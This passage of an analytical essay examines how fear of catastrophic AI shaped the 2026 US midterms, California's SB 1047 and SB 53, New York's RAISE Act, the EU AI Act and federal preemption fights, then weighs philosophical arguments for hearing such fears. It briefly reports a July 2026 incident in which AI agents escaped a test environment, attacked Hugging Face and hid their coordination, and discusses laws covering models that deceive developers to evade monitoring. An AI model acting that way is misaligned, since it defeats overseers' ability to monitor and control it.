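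White also counted crypto and AI money together, and found that the side with this money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. These were not all losses for the AI industry. The most expensive loss, in Ohio, was about crypto. In another, an Alabama House race, the AI money came from Public First, which wants stricter rules.

Win rates are even less reliable. A network that spends $10,000 on each of 90 candidates who are certain to win and $1 million on each of ten who lose can advertise a 90% success rate, even though 92% of its money backed losers. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that the AI networks copied, claimed a rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million backed losers.

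Spending on candidates in safe seats may still be useful to a donor, since a grateful winner is more likely to return the donor's calls. But it doesn't show that the donor can get anyone elected, and White argues that much of these groups' power in Congress depends on members believing that the groups can do so.

### The votes on data centres

Voters gave much clearer answers when they voted on data centres directly. They decided 41 local measures in ten states, almost twenty of them in Ohio, and the side opposed to development won 40. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement for data centres and other projects.

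Towns seldom vote on data centres unless somebody wants to build one, so the places with ballot measures were not a random sample of the country. But exit polls suggest that opposition was national. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre in their community. Most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates, so their opposition was rarely strong enough to change their vote for Congress.

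### Did voters endorse the fear of catastrophe?

The best evidence that fear of catastrophic AI influenced votes is an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the summer, only 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. However, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says the exit poll question was about AI data centres. If so, voters angry about a noisy data centre would have given the same answer as voters afraid of extinction.

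The question also let people call as many issues as they liked a major factor. When pollsters made voters choose, AI almost disappeared:

- Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, told a Newsweek webinar that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.
- In an NBC poll in October, 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue.
- In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 40% chose the economy as the top issue and about 30% the state of democracy.
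- Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, let 3,000 midterm voters choose five issues. Inflation and living costs led with 60%, ahead of jobs and the economy (39%) and healthcare (34%).

The 56% suggests that many voters were thinking about AI data centres, but the 1% suggests that hardly anyone voted mainly because of AI. Reason fairly points out that even 3% is a big rise for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024.

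Many other things also helped the Democrats. They flipped more than 40 House seats, and independents voted for them by 56% to 39%, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted by the president. When Xu and colleagues asked voters what message they wanted to send, 27% called for change and 24% chose a message against Trump.

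Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records that favoured the AI industry. This is evidence that those records hurt them only if a smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, and the article doesn't make that comparison. The governors' races are just as hard to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with tough positions on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, had also become more sceptical of data centres before the election.

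Electricity prices make it even harder to separate AI from the economy. According to Reason, they are voters' main worry about data centres, and a voter who blames a data centre for a higher bill could reasonably answer a questionnaire with either "AI" or "living costs". Andrews's campaign against "Data Center Darline" combined the two issues, accusing Graham of caring more about the president's data centre plans than about the cost of living.

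There is some sign of broader unease about AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the same webinar that general anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. That gives legislators decent grounds to think voters would accept AI regulation. It doesn't show that voters feared a catastrophe, and nobody seems to have asked them about that in exit polls.

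### How to separate the causes

The best test of whether fear of catastrophe changed votes would be interviews with the same people before the September warnings, soon afterwards, and again after the election. If people who began to expect a catastrophe in September switched candidates more often than others with the same party and view of the economy, the fear probably had an effect. Interviews that start after the election are much weaker evidence, because people tend to adjust their reasons to fit how they voted.

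To find out whether campaigning on AI helped particular candidates, researchers should compare them with others from the same party in similar districts. If Democrats in such districts gained six points on average, and those who campaigned on AI safety also gained six, the national swing explains their success. If they gained eight, the issue may have added two. A rough comparison that Reason cites found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to feature data centres.

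The effect of electricity bills is easier to isolate. If bills are the main reason people oppose data centres, opposition should be strongest where bills have risen most and should fall when a developer pays for its own power. A survey could also ask some people whether they would accept a data centre and others whether they would accept a factory that uses as much electricity and water. Any extra opposition to the data centre would be about AI or the companies behind it, and a follow-up question could measure how much of it concerned jobs, surveillance or human survival.

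Researchers can't tell from election results whether the money deterred legislators. They would have to ask the people who draft bills whether members dropped or revived any AI proposals after seeing what happened to Bores.

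## Which proposed restrictions became law, and in what form?

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, but California, New York and the European Union had. The two state laws mostly require developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, and the European law goes somewhat further. California shows most clearly how stricter demands were dropped. Its legislature passed a fairly strict bill in 2024, the governor vetoed it, and a much milder one became law a year later.

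### What California's first bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first bill, SB 1047. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped shape and promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, and Encode Justice is a youth group that campaigns on AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, wanted a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and others who can't afford their own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, somebody made a deal to combine this goal with those of the other two groups.

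The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had duties at several stages:

- Before training, secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included a testing procedure.
- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
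- Hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model's acts, carried out with little human oversight, that would be crimes if a person committed them. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power had to ask whether a customer planned to train a covered model, and had to be able to shut off that customer's access.

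The developer decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state's attorney general could sue if the developer had not taken "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. This was not licensing, because no agency had to approve a model.

Wiener had already softened the bill to get it this far. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", removed the threat of perjury charges, and limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for some of these changes, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments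 from Anthropic*. A few amendments made the bill stricter, for example by requiring developers to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, and auditors to follow binding rules.

### The veto

Most of the industry still opposed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google warned it would make California one of the world's worst places to develop AI, and that more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it. OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security, that states would compete with Washington for the few people who understand them, and that companies might leave California. It asked for federal rules instead. Its point about scarce expertise was reasonable, but two years later there were no federal rules.

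Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after its changes were added, and Elon Musk backed it too, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which made it hard to believe opponents' claim that it was a plot by big AI companies to shut out smaller rivals. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed was fair, Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

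The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 54 of the Assembly's 80 members, so supporters would have been five votes short there even if everyone who had backed the bill voted to override.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules with a better basis in evidence. Wiener replied that Newsom was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

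Astral Codex Ten even doubts that anybody sincerely held the view about small models. It suggests that Newsom was repaying wealthy technology investors, above all Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. The post offers no direct evidence for this, and it comes from the side that had just lost. It is also not quite right that nobody held the view, since three trade associations made the same argument in writing a year later, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model without being a tech giant. But they may not have wanted small developers regulated either, because the argument is useful to anyone who wants a bill to fail.

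The bill Newsom signed in 2025 is a better indication of his reasons. It used the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserved most duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, so it focused even more on large developers. His main stated objection to SB 1047 therefore can't explain why he treated the two bills differently. His request for better evidence is a somewhat more plausible explanation, because he had appointed a group of experts in the meantime and the new bill followed some of their advice.

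### What came back in 2025

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a chance that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
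|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test for critical harm before release, hold back a model with unreasonable risk, and pay for a yearly audit | Publish how the company tests and a summary of the results, with no set test, no bar to clear and no audit |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls | Nothing |
| Liability | A duty of reasonable care, with damages if the attorney general sued | No new liability for harm |
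| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Only employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if there was harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not there was harm |

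SB 1047 would have allowed a maximum penalty of $100 million for a first violation, and $300 million for a later one, if the model's training had used $1 billion of computing. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a large developer as the law defines one. But the attorney general can use the SB 53 penalty more easily, because it doesn't require waiting until someone is hurt.

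A large developer now has to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it writes the framework itself. It can weaken a promise at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the law mainly makes it harder to do this quietly. Publication is of some use to critics. In August 2026, for example, Bernie Sanders used Meta's published promises against it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how the two reporting rules differ, assuming OpenAI's models were large enough to count. SB 1047 covered any incident in which a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report the attack. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophic damage, and this attack caused none. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring,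 and the agents had tried to hide their coordination. OpenAI would have to report that within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the company's lawyers could dispute. Neither text would have forbidden the test, since SB 1047's ban on dangerous models exempted reasonable evaluation.

The whistleblower rules are narrower too. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety is protected only by California's general employment law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. The new rules don't protect contractors who test models for dangers. They cover only reports to officials and managers, so a post on X like Jacob Coxon's would not qualify.

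But some of SB 53 was new. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls the law's requirement to report dangerous deception a world first.

### How SB 53 lost its teeth

SB 53 started out stricter. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists what Wiener removed "to address opposition concerns":

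- independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers
- protection for contractors who blow the whistle
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, now $1 million
- the lower revenue threshold of $100 million, now $500 million.

The experts the governor had asked for evidence had emphasised independent safety evaluation, so their advice does not easily explain why the audits were dropped. They had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

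Even then, the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless Wiener changed it again. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct violations. Anthropic supported the bill and contrasted its disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

People who fear catastrophe clearly influenced what SB 53 covers. Its sponsors included Encode and the Secure AI Project, and its supporters included AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, as well as unions and children's charities. The law mentions engineered weapons and models that evade their developers' control, which the unions and charities don't usually campaign about. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2024 that the actors' union seemed ready to back nearly any bill against AI. The unions and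 charities strengthened the campaign for SB 53, but there is little sign that they chose its subject.

People who fear catastrophic AI had much less influence over how strict the law became. CalCompute, the provision least related to catastrophic risk, remained largely unchanged across both bills, but it depends on the legislature funding it.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still pending. As passed, it required large developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 had.

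Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it afterwards, as the state's governors often do. The agreed version followed SB 53 closely. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

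The evidence about who caused New York's law is similar to the evidence for California's. Its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, had campaigned on catastrophic risk, and the harms in the bill were mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. But Governor Hochul decided which parts survived, and by then California's SB 53, a milder law signed by another Democratic governor, gave her both a text to copy and an argument against going much further.

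### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules for general-purpose models came later, mostly after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for voluntary codes instead of binding rules for these models. Together they had nearly half the EU's population and needed only one more country to block the law. The final deal kept binding rules but put the heaviest duties on providers of a small group of models with "systemic risk".

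A model is presumed to belong to that group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The European Commission can add others on grounds such as their abilities or number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. A developer in this group has to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
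- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so people who fear catastrophe directly influenced its details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still meet its duties under the Act.

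It is harder to credit people who fear catastrophic AI with the existence of the rules on general-purpose models than with the provision on loss of control. European companies that build products on American models wanted the makers of those models to carry more of the legal burden, and publishers wanted rules on copyright. Either group could have supported a chapter on general-purpose models without fearing extinction, but both had much less reason to ask for a provision on loss of control.

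Europe's law requires developers to send their safety plans to regulators privately, while California's SB 53 requires them to publish less detailed plans, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener points out.

The main delay so far has affected rules that address concerns other than catastrophic risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but it did not propose postponing the duties for systemic risk. A campaigner against biased hiring software could fairly complain that the Commission treated catastrophic risks more favorably.

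### Winning once in Washington

Companies that oppose state AI laws can fight them in each legislature or ask Congress to override them all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, not the usual 60 votes, but its provisions must concern money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the ban on enforcement to federal funding for broadband.

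On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz had negotiated a shorter, five-year ban with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, but the deal collapsed when she withdrew the night before the vote. Once the ban was certain to fail, nearly everybody voted against it, including Cruz.

Groups that fear catastrophe had campaigned against the ban, but powerful politicians also opposed it for other reasons. Blackburn was mainly worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Given this opposition, the ban might well have failed even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

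After Congress also left preemption out of its annual defence bill, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order can deter states from passing laws, but overriding a state law takes Congress or a court, and Congress had not done so by early December 2026.

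A federal override would be easy to impose on California, because SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 likewise overrides city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, but it replaces them with state rules, whereas the House's ten-year ban contained no federal safety rules to replace what it removed.

### The bills still pending

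Later proposals for preemption offered something in return. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would override some state laws for three years. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A temporary override would hurt campaigners less than a permanent one, but three years is a long time in AI, and a later Congress could extend the override.

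On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size, including risk plans, incident reports and independent audits. The audits would restore one of the requirements dropped from California's bills. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). A new Congress meets in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

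Maria Cantwell was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee after the Democrats' victory in November. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she has a stricter plan, in which a federal agency would set safety standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test them continuously. The standards would cover loss of control and agents that escape from test environments, and developers would have to report AI that improves itself unsafely. The six-point framework has no legal text, and she has not specified the penalties. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was also only an outline in November.

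### How far up the ladder

The table covers the United States, Britain and the EU, and starts with the mildest restriction.

| Restriction | Debated | Passed by a legislature | In force by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Widely | California, New York, EU | California and the EU, with New York to follow in January 2027 |
| Testing | Widely | EU, and California in SB 1047 | EU |
| Safety standards | California, New York, EU, Congress | California and New York, until their governors intervened, and the EU in a general form | EU, as a duty to reduce systemic risk |
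| Licensing | Congress | None | None |
| Pause | Congress | None | None |
| Ban on superintelligence | Congress, British Parliament | None | None |

One explanation for this pattern is that each person who could stop a bill had something removed from it as a compromise. The best evidence is that two state legislatures passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and in both cases a governor stopped it. The committee's list of changes to SB 53 also supports this explanation.

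The other explanation is that the industry accepted duties it already met. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already started publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Wiener's office presented the bill as writing voluntary commitments into law, and Anthropic wrote that it would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed. On this view, the warnings achieved little, because the companies would have done most of what the law required anyway.

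The law did more than codify existing habits, since it also covered reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, and trade associations fought the bill to the end. A legal duty also matters most when a company wants to drop a voluntary practice. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Some of the voluntary commitments came after the public warnings of 2023, when companies had good reason to expect regulation, so they may have been partly a result of the same campaign.

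Veto points seem to better explain why the strict duties disappeared, while industry practice better explains which duties were left. These explanations are hard to separate because a governor who wants to avoid a fight will settle on what companies already do. The fate of independent audits could help distinguish them. Wiener had to drop audits in 2025, but the companies that signed Trump's accord in September 2026 promised external reviews. If Congress now requires audits with the industry's consent, while a bar on dangerous releases still fails, that would suggest that laws mostly follow what companies have already agreed to do. If Cantwell's committee gets binding standards passed over companies' opposition, control of the veto points will matter more.

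## Why should people who fear catastrophe be heard?

California and New York kept the disclosure duties that people who fear catastrophic AI had asked for and dropped the strictest demands. Whether that was unfair depends on what a government owes a minority with a grave fear. It could owe them a hearing, some influence on the decision, or a veto.

In a legislature of 100 members, two who fear a catastrophe could be given voice, weight or a veto. With voice, they can make their case before the vote and get an answer, but may still lose 98 to 2. With weight, they have more influence than their two votes would give them, for example through reserved seats on the committee that drafts the bill. With a veto, they can block any bill. Voice needs the least justification, because it takes up other people's time but leaves the majority free to decide.

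Arguments for hearing people who fear catastrophic AI should also hold for a group whose fear is just as sincere but mistaken. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The collider started up that September, a judge dismissed the case, and the Earth was unharmed.

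### A say for everyone at risk

According to the all-affected principle, people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition: people without a say are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can barely control. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. People should have a say in decisions that could gravely affect them.
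2. A decision to build much more powerful AI could kill anyone on Earth.
3. So everyone on Earth should have a say in that decision.

Sceptics dispute the second premise, but their objection matters less in the version that the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed in 2007. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates this version as including everyone whose interests would probably be at stake in "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". The wording is broad to avoid circularity, since the people a decision affects depend on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. Goodin accepts that this would ideally let everyone in the world vote on everything, though he doubts it is politically possible.

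Such a generous principle gives a voice to people who fear AI, but also to the collider's critics and to patients who hope AI will find them a cure. Some philosophers would give more influence to people with more at stake. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* contrasts this with an equal chance to take part. The distinction is close to the one between weight and voice. Basing influence on stakes wouldn't help people who fear AI much, because extinction would kill the sceptics too.

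*Defining the demos* objects that when a group's decisions harm outsiders, the remedy is to limit what the group may do, not to give the outsiders a vote. A town shouldn't poison a river, even if it invites people from downstream to its meetings. Such limits work well when everyone agrees that there is poison in the river. But people disagree about how likely AI is to cause harm, and somebody has to settle that before setting a limit, so the people at risk still have a reason to want a hearing.

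Contractualist philosophers ask for a justification instead of a vote. In T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving probably passes this test, because most of the people whom drivers endanger also benefit from cars.

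Suppose AI gives a woman a one in 1,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe and a one in 100 chance of a cure for an illness that would otherwise kill her. She would struggle to find a reasonable objection to this, but she would have an obvious one if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten. Contractualism can't determine which number is right, but it requires the people who impose the risk to justify it. CERN, which runs the Large Hadron Collider, did this in a 2008 safety review. It pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

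### What dissent is good for

John Stuart Mill argued in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion is a mistake whether or not it is true. If the opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct an error. If it is partly true, they lose the part their own view was missing. Even if it is false, they no longer have to defend their own view and come to hold it as a prejudice. The last point applies to the collider's critics, since physicists now have a careful answer to them.

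But nobody has silenced people who fear AI. Mill's argument gives them a claim on officials' time only if governments also decide better when they listen to dissenters. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defended this view in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). Following John Dewey, Anderson treats a policy as an experiment that people revise when those who live with the results complain. In one of her examples, village forestry groups in South Asia excluded women and so lost the knowledge of the people who gathered much of the firewood.

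This model doesn't fit extinction well, because nobody could revise a policy afterwards. That makes it more important to hear dissent before a decision. Smaller failures can still provide some feedback, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a less diverse group whose members are individually better. But the model assumes that people recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. People can usually do this when fixing a bug, because the program starts working, but mostly can't when arguing about whether a future AI will escape human control. A more diverse group might just disagree more about that question.

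Dissent can also waste time. For decades, tobacco companies paid to keep alive doubts that smoking causes lung cancer, after scientists had answered them. The case for listening to a group is therefore strongest when it first raises a concern, and weakens each time the group repeats that concern without new evidence.

### Answering objections with reasons

Another argument comes from theorists of deliberative democracy, such as the philosopher Joshua Cohen. One version is:

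1. A law forces everyone to comply, including people who opposed it.
2. It is legitimate to force people only for reasons that they could reasonably accept.
3. Officials can't tell whether they have such reasons until they have tried to answer the serious objections.
4. So a decision that ignores a serious objection is less legitimate, even if most people support it.

The word "could" matters in the second premise because, if officials had to convince every objector, anyone stubborn enough would have a veto. CERN had given Wagner and Sancho a good answer in its published review, even though they went on to appeal.

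The Senate's hearing in July 2023 did worse by this standard. Richard Blumenthal told witnesses who had called for a pause that he didn't think it would happen, but that prediction wasn't a reason to oppose one. Gavin Newsom at least published his reasons when he vetoed California's first AI safety bill. They may not have been his real reasons, but they were public, so critics could compare them with the bill he signed a year later.

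By this argument, people who want restrictions must also justify them. A ban on superintelligence would force developers to stop building it, so its supporters owe a justification to those developers and to patients who hope for faster cures. It is less clear that a government forces anything on anyone by leaving AI companies alone. But if Congress overrides state AI laws, it uses its power to remove the protection those laws give people, so it owes them a justification too.

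### Who gets the committee's time

These arguments apply to almost anyone with a sincere fear, but officials can't hold a hearing for everyone. They could choose whom to hear by how many people share the fear, the evidence for it, its support among experts, or the size of the stakes.

| Ground | Collider critics in 2008 | People who fear catastrophic AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Very few | 27% of US voters thought extinction likely, and about 2% also ranked AI as a top issue |
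| Evidence | A theoretical possibility, with strong evidence against it | AI agents that escaped a test and hid their coordination, but no catastrophe |
| Expert support | Almost none among particle physicists | Experts deeply divided |
| Stakes | Everyone's life | Everyone's life |

The stakes are the same for both groups, so they can't be enough on their own to earn a hearing. Otherwise anyone could get priority by predicting the end of the world. Cremer and Kemp compare this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a self-proclaimed wizard promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal hardly believes him, but the reward is so large that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems to justify handing over the wallet.

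The number of people who share a fear shows how many want an answer, but it isn't a good guide to whether they are right. Expert support is a better guide, though the people who know a technology best often make their living from it, as particle physicists did with the collider. Evidence is more useful than numbers, expert support or the stakes for deciding how far to pursue a claim, but the stakes are still a good reason to check it carefully.

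Officials could apply this by first having staff read short submissions. If each takes an hour, one member of staff can read 400 in ten weeks. Groups whose claims the staff and their advisers can't answer would get a hearing, and the others would get a written reply. The collider's critics would have received a written reply about cosmic rays. People who fear AI would get a hearing, because nobody has a comparably good answer to their claims.

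### Who speaks for humanity?

Cremer and Kemp object that the study of existential risk grew out of a narrow, well-funded "techno-utopian" school. They say its members want humans to develop into something better (transhumanism), judge outcomes by total wellbeing (total utilitarianism), and often put the far future ahead of the present (strong longtermism). Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, even a billion years of fair and sustainable human life would count as an existential catastrophe if technology stopped advancing.

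Few people share these values. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticizes a forecast for treating the public as people for elites to protect.

Cremer and Kemp also worry that the response to a feared catastrophe could itself do great harm. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, and they could use the fear of extinction to justify extreme ones. Cremer and Kemp point out that the threat of nuclear war left the US president able to launch a nuclear attack alone. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear cameras and microphones in case someone invents a technology that could devastate civilisation.

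This is a strong objection to letting one school speak for everyone but a weak one to hearing that school, since Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people in the debate. They also accept that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. A parent can fear that AI will kill her children without holding a theory about the far future, and many people who asked for restrictions in 2026, including union members and clergy, had no obvious connection to the school.

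### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the distraction objection as two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies direct attention to the future.
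- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that, if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The paper finds little support for either premise. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. Newsom vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk but signed several about deepfakes. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one risk could increase attention to others. The paper concedes that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, could help people now but do little to prevent extinction. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, so readers may want to check the paper's examples carefully.

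Later evidence is mixed. In September 2026, the executives who wanted to leave safety to each company were the ones who played down the danger, which fits the paper's account. But the European Commission proposed delaying its rules on hiring and not those on systemic risk. Critics had predicted roughly this, though nothing shows that talk of extinction caused it.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that the distraction follows from longtermist reasoning, in which trillions of future people count, so even a tiny chance of saving them outweighs any injustice to people alive now. They add that this suits AI companies, because worrying about a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten the companies' current business.

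People who fear extinction can make their case by counting only people alive today. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is easily enough to justify a hearing. At a chance of one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, which is smaller than many present harms. Whether extinction should take priority over those harms therefore depends heavily on its probability.

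The point about companies is fair for voluntary safety research, which can make a company look responsible at little cost, but it is much less convincing for binding restrictions. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's first bill, and a ban on superintelligence would cost their investors a lot of money.

### Testimony and minority reports

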